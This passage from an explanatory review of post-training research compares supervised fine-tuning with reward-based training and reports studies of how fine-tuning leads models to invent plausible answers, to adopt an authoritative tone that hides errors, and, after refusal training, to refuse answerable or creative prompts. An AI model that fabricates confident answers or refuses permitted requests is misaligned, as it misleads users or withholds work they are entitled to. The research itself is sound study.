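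Reward-based training also tends to use more data, usually drawing several answers to each prompt, while an SFT dataset often contains just one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested the effect of this difference on Qwen models. SFT generalised much better when it was given as many correct answers as reward-based training had used, and it performed as well as reward-based training when the total number of sampled answers was the same for both. When the data also came from a careful mixture of sources, SFT generalised better than reward-based training. A mixture also worked much better than answers from a single larger model.

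Earlier comparisons differed in other ways. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the original card and navigation experiments used no long worked reasoning in SFT, and that another well-known comparison trained relatively briefly. Many studies also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is separate from whether it gained new ones.

Studies still disagree on this. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites one study in which SFT with worked reasoning and varied prompts generalised better than reward-based training, and others in which SFT made later reward-based training less effective. It also describes how some newer methods had appeared better than SFT followed by reward-based training because of software bugs, and how that sequence did best after researchers fixed them.

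### Why rewards may change a model less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation for why SFT damages existing abilities. It argues that when a task has many correct solutions, reward-based training tends to find one close to what the model already does. SFT moves the model towards the answers in the dataset, even if they are very different from its own.

They measure the distance between models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model p and a starting model p₀, it is:

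**KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) ÷ p₀(y))**, summed over all answers y.

This is also the quantity that the β term in InstructGPT's objective penalises on average.

Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number below 10. The starting model answers "7" with probability 0.4, "3" with probability 0.1 and "9", which is wrong, with probability 0.5. Rewards that favour both correct answers equally can double their probabilities, to 0.8 and 0.2, and eliminate the wrong answer. The trained model's distance from the starting model is then log 2, or 0.69. If SFT instead teaches the model to say "3" every time, the distance is log 10, or 2.30. If it teaches "7", the distance is 0.92. All three trained models always answer correctly, despite these different distances.

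Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, reward-based training converges on a fully correct solution. Of all such solutions the model can represent, it reaches the one closest to the original model, even without an explicit penalty for moving away.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. They did dozens of runs with different settings so that they could compare models that performed equally well on the new task. Reward-based training left the older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

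The distance between the starting and trained models on the new task predicted forgetting fairly well. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. These figures use a distance averaged over the starting model's answers, which worked slightly better than averaging over the trained model's answers.

For the image classifier, it was possible to calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model's own behaviour. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reward-based training did. This suggests that the choice of target answers causes the forgetting, and that SFT avoids it if those answers are close enough to the model's own.

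A further experiment bears on negative feedback. Using the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods:

| Source of the answers | Trains only on correct answers | Also trains against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
| Elsewhere | More forgetting (ordinary SFT) | More forgetting |

In this experiment, how well the model kept its old abilities depended heavily on the source of the answers it was trained on. Training against wrong answers made little difference to this, though it may still help a model learn a new task.

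### Tests of this account in 2026

SFT and reward-based training differ in many ways, so comparing them can't fully isolate the effect of training on a model's own answers. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, avoided this problem with distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token. This let them change which model wrote the training text while keeping everything else the same.

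The main experiments used a Llama teacher with 8 billion parameters and a student with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At the lower rate, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the text.

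Training on the student's own text consistently improved performance on harder versions of Countdown, a number puzzle like the card game, but the advantage did not reliably last through a later stage of reward-based training. These results suggest that training on its own text can help a model with harder variants of a task, even if that isn't what preserves older abilities.

The finding on learning rates also raises doubts about other comparisons. In the Sokoban and card experiments, Lin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for reward-based training. The objectives and batch sizes differ too, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but some of the damage that researchers attribute to SFT may come from larger updates.

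Other tests suggest that distance alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares distance and forgetting for two models and two datasets. On one dataset, models that had moved further forgot more, as expected. On the other, this correlation was often reversed on IFEval. Each correlation used only six cases, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

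*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a small experiment with two models that had moved almost equally far during training, by a different measure of distance. The model trained with SFT kept about 83% of its earlier performance, while the one trained on its own text with a teacher's guidance kept about 95%. This supports the idea that the source of the training text matters, but it does not support the idea that the source matters only because it affects how far the model moves.

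In theory, too, a model that changes little on a new task might still forget an old one. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), small changes on the new task protect the old one only when the new prompts resemble the old ones. A model could change very little on chemistry questions and still change a lot on poetry.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a new version of the varied-wording argument, using a simple mathematical model of classification. In this model, training on correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting, because it also fits the particular style of the answers, which can shift the boundary between one meaning and another. Exact reward-based training from a balanced starting point avoids this because it treats all wordings of a correct answer alike. The proof covers one-token answers and a linear model, so it shows a possible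 cause of forgetting but not how much it matters in a large language model.

### Evidence from open instructions

Nearly all the experiments above trained models on tasks with checkable answers. The RLSR study from the previous section instead used open-ended instructions and rewarded answers that were close in meaning to a reference answer. Wang and colleagues compared the models' chat answers and also tested the models on IFEval's precise constraints. The table shows scores for two base models and two instruction datasets.

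| Base model and data | Before | SFT | Rewards | SFT, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Tülu | 18.0 | 58.4 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 8B, Infinity | 18.0 | 46.2 | 17.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 7B, Tülu | 42.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 7B, Infinity | 42.0 | 50.4 | 55.5 | 54.7 |

SFT made Llama much better at following constraints, while training with rewards alone barely changed this or made it slightly worse. Rewarding similar meaning probably does little to teach constraints such as "use no commas", which hardly affect meaning. The Llama base model also followed few constraints at the start, so it produced few good examples to reinforce. Qwen started with a much higher score, and training it with rewards alone worked about as well as SFT.

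General knowledge shows the opposite pattern. On the Tülu data, SFT lowered the Llama model's MMLU score from 65.4 to 57.0, while reward-based training lowered it only to 65.0. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the score fell from 33.0 to 23.1 after SFT and to 32.7 after reward-based training. The Qwen model's score on school mathematics fell from 81.5 to 73.5 after SFT but rose to 83.2 after reward-based training. These results fit the view that reward-based training changes a model less. However, SFT used a higher learning rate than reward-based training, by a factor of 30 for Llama and 10 for Qwen, which could also explain some of the losses.

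Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, designed their rewards specifically for constraints. They started with 3,000 instructions and used GPT-4o to add up to five constraints to each, such as a format, a style or a word limit. A program checked the constraints that could be tested with exact rules. For the rest, the team trained a classifier on the model's own answers, labelling an answer as satisfying a constraint if the prompt had included that constraint and as failing if it hadn't. Training began with one constraint per prompt and added the others gradually, so that the model could earn some reward from the start.

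In one example, the task was to write a poem about a curious cat, with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Before training, the model wrote 15 sentences with many commas and no title. After training, it met all three conditions.

The SFT comparison used the same prompts, with answers from larger models. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been instruction-tuned. CFBench and FollowBench also test whether answers meet several constraints.

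| Further training | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| SFT | 74.5 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Rewards | 78.9 | 52.0 | 57.5 |

A second Qwen model, already trained on another model's reasoning, showed the same pattern. It gained 10 points on IFEval from reward-based training and one point from supervised fine-tuning.

Ren and colleagues included mathematics and science problems in the training data to protect general abilities, but performance still fell on some general benchmarks. They attribute the drop to a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions.

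Two models trained with rewards also improved on constraints unlike those in training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 54.2 to 56.7 on AgentIF, which uses long instructions for AI agents, but only from 15.2 to 15.6 on MultiChallenge, which uses conversations with several turns. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.1 points on AgentIF and 7.3 on MultiChallenge but got worse at general writing. These gains show that reward-based training can carry over to new kinds of instruction, but the published comparison with SFT covers only familiar kinds of constraint, so it is unclear whether SFT would carry over less well.

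## Does copying example answers teach a model to make things up?

Training a language model to copy example answers can make it less truthful if those answers contain facts the base model doesn't know. In experiments, tuned models answered questions they had no basis for answering and got some facts wrong that the base model had got right. Developers can reduce both problems by changing the example answers or how they train the model on them, but the strongest remedy for guessing also makes a model decline some questions it could have answered.

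### The imitation argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, put forward the argument in a 2023 talk, which the technology news site The Decoder summarised. Goldberg sets it out in more detail:

1. Trainers don't know which facts the base model learned in pretraining.
2. Some of the example answers they write or collect will therefore contain facts that the model lacks.
3. If the model has the fact, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer from its own knowledge.
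4. If the model lacks the fact, SFT still raises the probability of the given answer. The model may simply memorise that question and answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful.
5. If the training carries over to other questions instead, the model learns to make up plausible answers.

Schulman gave the example of a fine-tuning question about the genre of *Star Wars*. If the base model already has the answer, it only learns to state that answer. But if the question is about the name of the Han Solo spin-off and *Solo* never appeared in the pretraining data, the model learns to produce a title anyway, since the SFT objective treats both examples alike.

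Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", but steps 4 and 5 leave open whether a model memorises or generalises, and only experiments can settle that. Some readers of the post also objected that updating all of a model's weights might teach it the missing fact, as pretraining does. Whether reward-based training is needed, as Schulman and Goldberg both conclude, is a separate question.

The argument applies to requests for knowledge, such as a question about the common causes of flu. Much of FLAN's data instead involves summarising, translating or answering questions about a supplied text, so the prompt contains the facts. Only one of its 12 clusters consists of questions answered from memory, although commonsense questions also require some outside knowledge. The argument is therefore a bigger concern for later chat datasets, which contain long explanations and advice, than for most of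 FLAN's examples.

### Copying a stronger model

The argument also implies a risk in training a model on a stronger model's answers, as Stanford did for Alpaca, because those answers will contain facts that the weaker model lacks. Schulman predicted that the weaker model would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often. Goldberg adds that it might learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the stronger model lacked those answers.

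Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tuned LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers. One dataset was a broad mixture, mostly of conversations that users had posted online. The other had about 6,000 short factual questions in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of benchmark questions each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

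| Tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the broadly tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had copied ChatGPT's style well. GPT-4 judged 98% of their answers authoritative in tone, compared with 57% for untuned LLaMA. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss the mistakes in these answers.

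The lower scores after broad tuning fit Schulman's prediction, but the higher scores after tuning on factual questions complicate it. The answers to those questions also came from ChatGPT, and some presumably contained facts that LLaMA lacked. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmark. The benchmark also requires an exact match, so an invented answer and an admission of ignorance both count as wrong. A better test would sort the questions by whether the model could answer them before tuning.

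### Training on unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a mid-sized PaLM 2 base model from Google on factual questions. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer built from the most likely token at each step and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

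| Category | Share of questions | Base model's answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 24% | Top answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | 23% | Top answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | 17% | Only some random samples correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
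| Unknown | 36% | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The team trained the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of facts the model did not know, then tested it on other questions of the same kinds, such as where places are or who founded organisations. The test facts did not appear in training, so the model had to answer from what it already knew, and the team treated lower accuracy as a sign of hallucination.

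The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy was usually highest after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones clearly lowered accuracy.

A simple formula described test accuracy well, accounting for 86% of its variation:

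**accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U**

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the total number of training examples, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the training examples are unknown, learning all of them raises U from 0 to 0.5 and lowers accuracy by 4.15 points. With such a dataset, measured accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

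This result counts against the claim in step 4 of the argument that memorising an unknown answer does no harm, because the harm appeared as the model memorised those answers. It also partly answers the objection from Goldberg's readers. Fine-tuning did teach the new facts, but it did so slowly and made the model worse on other facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. The last column of the table shows how well each model answered highly known questions, which the base model had got right with every prompt.

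| Training facts | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model got about 44% of the highly known questions wrong. Models did better overall when they trained on facts the base model sometimes got right than when they trained only on the best-known facts, mainly because they then handled other such less certain facts better. A developer who filters a dataset should therefore keep some of these facts.

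Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven relations that were absent from training, though each learned fact had a smaller effect there, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. For example, training on unknown facts about where places are could lower accuracy on who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues think this probably shows that the model learned a general habit of answering without a basis in its knowledge. The experiments used one model and only factual questions with short answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary instruction tuning.

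### How models answer unfamiliar questions

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* makes a more specific prediction about guessing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that when a model can't connect questions with their answers, it can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers are common. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as:

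**P(y) = the distribution over answers that minimises total loss on the unfamiliar training examples**

The model's distribution over answers to unfamiliar questions doesn't depend on the question. For SFT, it matches how often each answer appears among the unfamiliar training examples. Suppose the training data includes 100 questions about the birthplaces of obscure people, and the answer is "London" for 40, "Paris" for 35 and "Rome" for 25. A model that has no information about these people does best by giving the three cities probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If trainers change all 100 answers to "I don't know", the model does best by always answering "I don't know" to these questions.

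Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were still evenly spread. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters. The model trained on the second set moved towards 50% each for B and C, whatever the correct answer was.

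They then compared three training sets based on TriviaQA:

- **Correct answers throughout.** The model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" for unfamiliar questions.** The model increasingly said that it didn't know.
- **"I don't know" for randomly chosen questions, equally often.** The model's use of the phrase didn't vary with how familiar a question was.

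This experiment is strong evidence for the imitation argument, because models either invented answers to the same questions or admitted ignorance, depending on the unfamiliar examples they were trained on. It also shows that a model doesn't learn when to admit ignorance just from seeing the phrase often. The main results were similar with Mistral 7B. The theory applies best to completely unfamiliar questions, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it explains less about partly familiar ones.

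Long answers can raise the same problem. If a training biography includes details the model hasn't already learned, the model may learn to write detailed biographies of people it has learned little about. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) describes tuned models that begin with a correct answer and then add false details. The researchers suspect that the models were copying the length and detail of their training answers after running out of relevant knowledge.

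### Why models lose facts they already knew

A habit of guessing doesn't easily explain why a model would forget where Milan is. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this forgetting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, where they define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

Their main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested it on other facts that the base model had known well. In the first pass or two through the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable, so training on question answering alone had not caused the drop.

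Self-distillation cut the loss to about 2 points. The team first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. It then trained on both known and unknown facts, with a penalty for moving away from the saved copy's predictions:

**loss = ordinary SFT loss + λ × KL(saved copy ‖ current model)**

The KL divergence is averaged over the tokens in the training data, and the strength of the penalty is set by λ, which was 1 here. The team adjusted the sharpness of both models' probabilities before comparing them. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, finishing within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT.

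If new facts aren't needed, a simpler solution is to train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. A model trained this way learned the answer format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93.1% accuracy on the test facts. Other ways of limiting changes to the weights left accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

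Both remedies also helped when the team tuned the model on 15,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers on AlpacaEval and how accurate each model was on a separate set of facts.

| Training | Answers preferred | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
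| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary SFT left factual accuracy only about 2.5 points below the base model's, but 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run. The 15-point loss came from a dataset built to contain many new facts, so it probably overstates the loss from a typical instruction dataset.

### The interference account

Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to interference. A network represents similar things in similar ways, so teaching it about one place can alter its answers about another. To test this, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

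The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 at any scale tested. If the main cause were a limit on how many facts the model could store, both sets should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

The team also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured the similarity between the base model's representations of these names and of real cities, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

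| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more similar the representations, the more the model forgot.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model of memory. It represents each place as a vector k, called a key, and each possible answer as a vector u. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Training on a new place j with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old place h by:

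**change = η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩**

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is larger when two vectors point in similar directions. η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The left factor measures how strongly the new fact pushes towards answer y, and the right factor measures how much the two places' keys overlap.

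Suppose the model's score for "Milan is in Italy" is 5 and its score for "Milan is in Greece" is 4. Training it on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds 2 points to Greece's score for Bergadena. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1.4 to 5.4, and the model now outputs Greece for Milan. If a random identifier with an overlap of 0.1 replaces Bergadena, the score rises only to 4.2, and the model still outputs Italy. The example ignores changes to Italy's score and treats many small updates as one.

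When the model learns many facts, their effects partly cancel because they push towards different countries. The remaining interference depends on M × (average squared overlap), where M is the number of new facts. For example, 10,000 facts with an overlap of 0.2 and a million with an overlap of 0.02 both give 400, so they should do similar damage. The model is more likely to forget a fact if the correct answer led the next-best one by only a small margin.

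The theory predicts which names will do more damage, but not how much. If the measured similarities were the overlaps in the formula, a million random identifiers should do as much damage as about 400,000 realistic names, because the squared ratio of the similarities, (0.45 ÷ 0.71)², is about 0.4. In the experiments, a million identifiers caused a drop of at most 4 points, which is smaller than the drop caused by 10,000 realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative and use only the ranking of similarities.

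Ghosh and colleagues found something similar in ordinary instruction tuning. They report that when tuned models made factual mistakes, the wrong words often came from training examples about related subjects. In one test, the tuning data contained about 81% of the words whose first token the base model would have been unlikely to choose. That figure is weak evidence on its own, since a dataset of 52,000 answers contains most common words.

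They also found less borrowing and better factual accuracy with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. However, LoRA prevented little forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' tests. It may help with ordinary instructions because the model learns less from them, rather than because LoRA protects old facts while the model learns new ones.

### Removing claims the model can't recall

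Interference training experiments change how a model learns facts it doesn't know, but developers can also remove those facts from the example answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) removed them from human-written answers to 3,468 English requests, all taken from Open Assistant.

Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into separate claims. For each claim that requires knowledge, another model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradicting one. The other model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model, 79.4% of the knowledge claims counted as known.

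Becker and colleagues compared this with other ways of changing the training answers. They asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Their factuality score is the average percentage of supported claims per biography, and it counts a refusal as 100%.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Factuality score |
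|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Written by the base model | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Written by the base model, then checked and rewritten | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Original, without claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Original, without claims the model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Much of the rise from 34.1 to 76.4 comes from refusals, which count as perfect answers. In the biographies the model did write, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the model mostly refused to write about people on whom the original version had made many mistakes.

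After the change, the number of supported claims roughly halved, but the number of false or unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to 2,000 based on the table's totals. Someone checking medical facts may prefer this trade-off, while someone looking for leads to verify might not.

Answers written by the base model itself brought no improvement. A model's own text may contain invented facts, and SFT then reinforces them.

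Recall Rewrite also adds refusals to the training data, which could explain the result even if removing claims had no effect. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test with three training sets. Each set had the same requests, with 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers, but the share of known claims in the other answers differed between sets.

| Known claims, as a share of knowledge claims | Refusals | Share of claims supported | Factuality score |
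|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

With the same number of refusals in training, the model declined to write 214 biographies when the other training answers contained only known claims, and 4 when all their knowledge claims were unknown. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that "I don't know" helps only when trainers put it on the right examples. It also suggests that partial cleaning may achieve little, since the results were almost the same whether 50% or 0% of the claims were known. The answers with only unknown claims were also shorter on average, so the three sets differed in more than their share of known claims.

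The method also worked on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, though the effect was smaller. The biography score rose from 35.2 to 56.6, while refusals rose from 3 to 120 and supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. On a broader test covering 500 people, places and other subjects, the Qwen model's score rose from 74.4 to 84.1 with only 55 refusals.

The Qwen model also became more likely to refuse questions it should have answered. On questions about invented concepts, it refused 66.3% of the unanswerable ones, up from 43.9%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, most of them creative-writing tasks that needed no facts.

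### Lost facts and guesses

The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues measure different errors, which may be why they seem to support different causes. Suppose a base model has learned where Milan is but not where Benedict is. If it puts Milan in Greece after fine-tuning, it has lost a fact, and Kaplan and colleagues count this kind of error. If it puts Benedict in Texas, the answer is a guess. The biography test mainly captures guesses because many of its details are obscure.

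There is good evidence that both a habit of guessing and interference play a role. Realistic names did far more damage than random identifiers even though both datasets contained the same number of unknown facts, which a habit of guessing can't easily explain. But a model trained on known claims refused 214 biographies while one trained on unknown claims refused 4, a difference that is hard to attribute to interference.

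Kaplan and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out a habit of guessing, because it tested only questions that the base model could answer. The random identifiers were also easy to recognise, so a model could learn to make up a country for anything that looks like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without doing the same for ordinary place names.

Gekhman and colleagues' results could reflect both mechanisms. Interference can explain why the model got highly known facts wrong, and perhaps why the damage was smaller for new relations. But the effect of learning known facts was also smaller for those relations, so the smaller damage isn't clear evidence for interference.

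Self-distillation protects known facts, but the saved copy of the model was trained to answer every question, so staying close to it doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance. Removing unknown claims from the training data should help with both problems because it leaves the model fewer new facts to learn. However, Becker and colleagues did not measure forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues did not measure refusals.

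### Can SFT teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Schulman argued that SFT can show a model how to express uncertainty but not when to do so, because trainers don't know which facts the model has learned. However, trainers can find out by testing it, and Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) built an SFT method, *R-Tuning*, on this idea. They asked the base model every question in the training set, then added "I am sure" to the training answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

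They tested the method on three sets of questions that are unanswerable because they rest on false assumptions or invented concepts. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates across these sets. The instructions for the base and ordinarily tuned models included permission to refuse.

| Model | Base model | Ordinary SFT | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 7–19% | 1–5% | 87–96% |
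| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 2–17% | 18–35% | 95–99% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 5–28% | 2–12% | 96–98% |

R-Tuning clearly taught the models to refuse unanswerable questions. The results also complicate the claim that ordinary SFT teaches models to make things up. The three base models already answered most of these questions. SFT made guessing more common in two of them but made the third more likely to refuse, so it can't have created the habit in that model.

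A model that refuses most unanswerable questions may also refuse questions it could answer, so Zhang and colleagues also measured average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning usually scored better than ordinary SFT, but less reliably on subjects outside the training data. On one dataset of factual questions, it raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on new subjects from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 78.1 to 74.6. Models trained with R-Tuning also stated only two levels of confidence, sure and unsure.

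Gekhman and colleagues tried a simpler version, replacing the answers to all unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Trained on the original answers, it had answered every question and got 43.0% right. Across all test questions, relabelling reduced wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%, but also reduced correct answers from 43.0% to 36.3%. Long training no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered, so relabelling seemed to prevent much of the damage from unknown facts.

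The loss of correct answers can be larger. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that this kind of training lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%, because the model refused many questions it could have answered. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 24.65% to 15.93%. They identify two causes:

- **Similar questions with opposite labels.** A model may know one fact and not another even though it represents the two questions almost identically. Training then tells it to answer one and refuse the other, and it can't reliably tell them apart.
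- **Outdated labels.** Trainers decide what the model knows before fine-tuning, but its answers change during training. In a test on MMLU, brief training on well-known questions improved performance on 69% of the questions that the model had initially done badly on. The data would still have taught it to refuse those questions.

Their method, CRaFT, addresses both causes by selecting examples based on how consistent the model's answers are as well as whether they are right, and by dropping questions on which a trial round of training improves those answers. Zhu and colleagues report better overall performance than with labels based on correctness alone.

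Finding out what a model knows also takes a lot of work. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to sort their dataset, and Becker and colleagues needed another model to write questions, judge answers and rewrite text. Researchers must repeat this for each base model, because one model may know a fact that another doesn't. What counts as unknown can also depend on the documents a model retrieves, so *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sets the training answers according to what the model can answer with those documents.

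Training a model both to admit ignorance and to refuse harmful requests can also damage its other abilities if done in the wrong order. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested both orders, using CRaFT to train the model to admit ignorance. Safety training followed by CRaFT substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct factual answers. The reverse order preserved both and still taught the model the two kinds of refusal.

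## Does reward-based training make models more truthful?

Reward-based training can make a model more truthful, but only if the reward scores a wrong answer lower than an admission of ignorance. In one experiment, rewarding only correct answers almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, and training on general preferences has often produced longer answers with more false claims. Rewards designed for truthfulness have sharply reduced mistakes, though sometimes the models also gave fewer correct or helpful answers.

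### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score for answering is:

**p − c(1 − p)**

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when:

**p > c ÷ (1 + c)**

The table applies the formula to three penalties. The last column gives the expected score for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

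| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess, however unlikely it is to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, which earns zero points. With a penalty of 1 point, the same guess has an expected score of about −0.99.

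The score for abstaining matters as much as the penalty. If "I don't know" earns *a* points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*a* + *c*) ÷ (1 + *c*). If a wrong answer and an abstention each lose one point, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

The formula gives the best strategy, but a model doesn't calculate it during training. A model can learn from rewards when to abstain only if it already says "I don't know" some of the time and has some internal signal that separates questions it usually gets right from those it doesn't.

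### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

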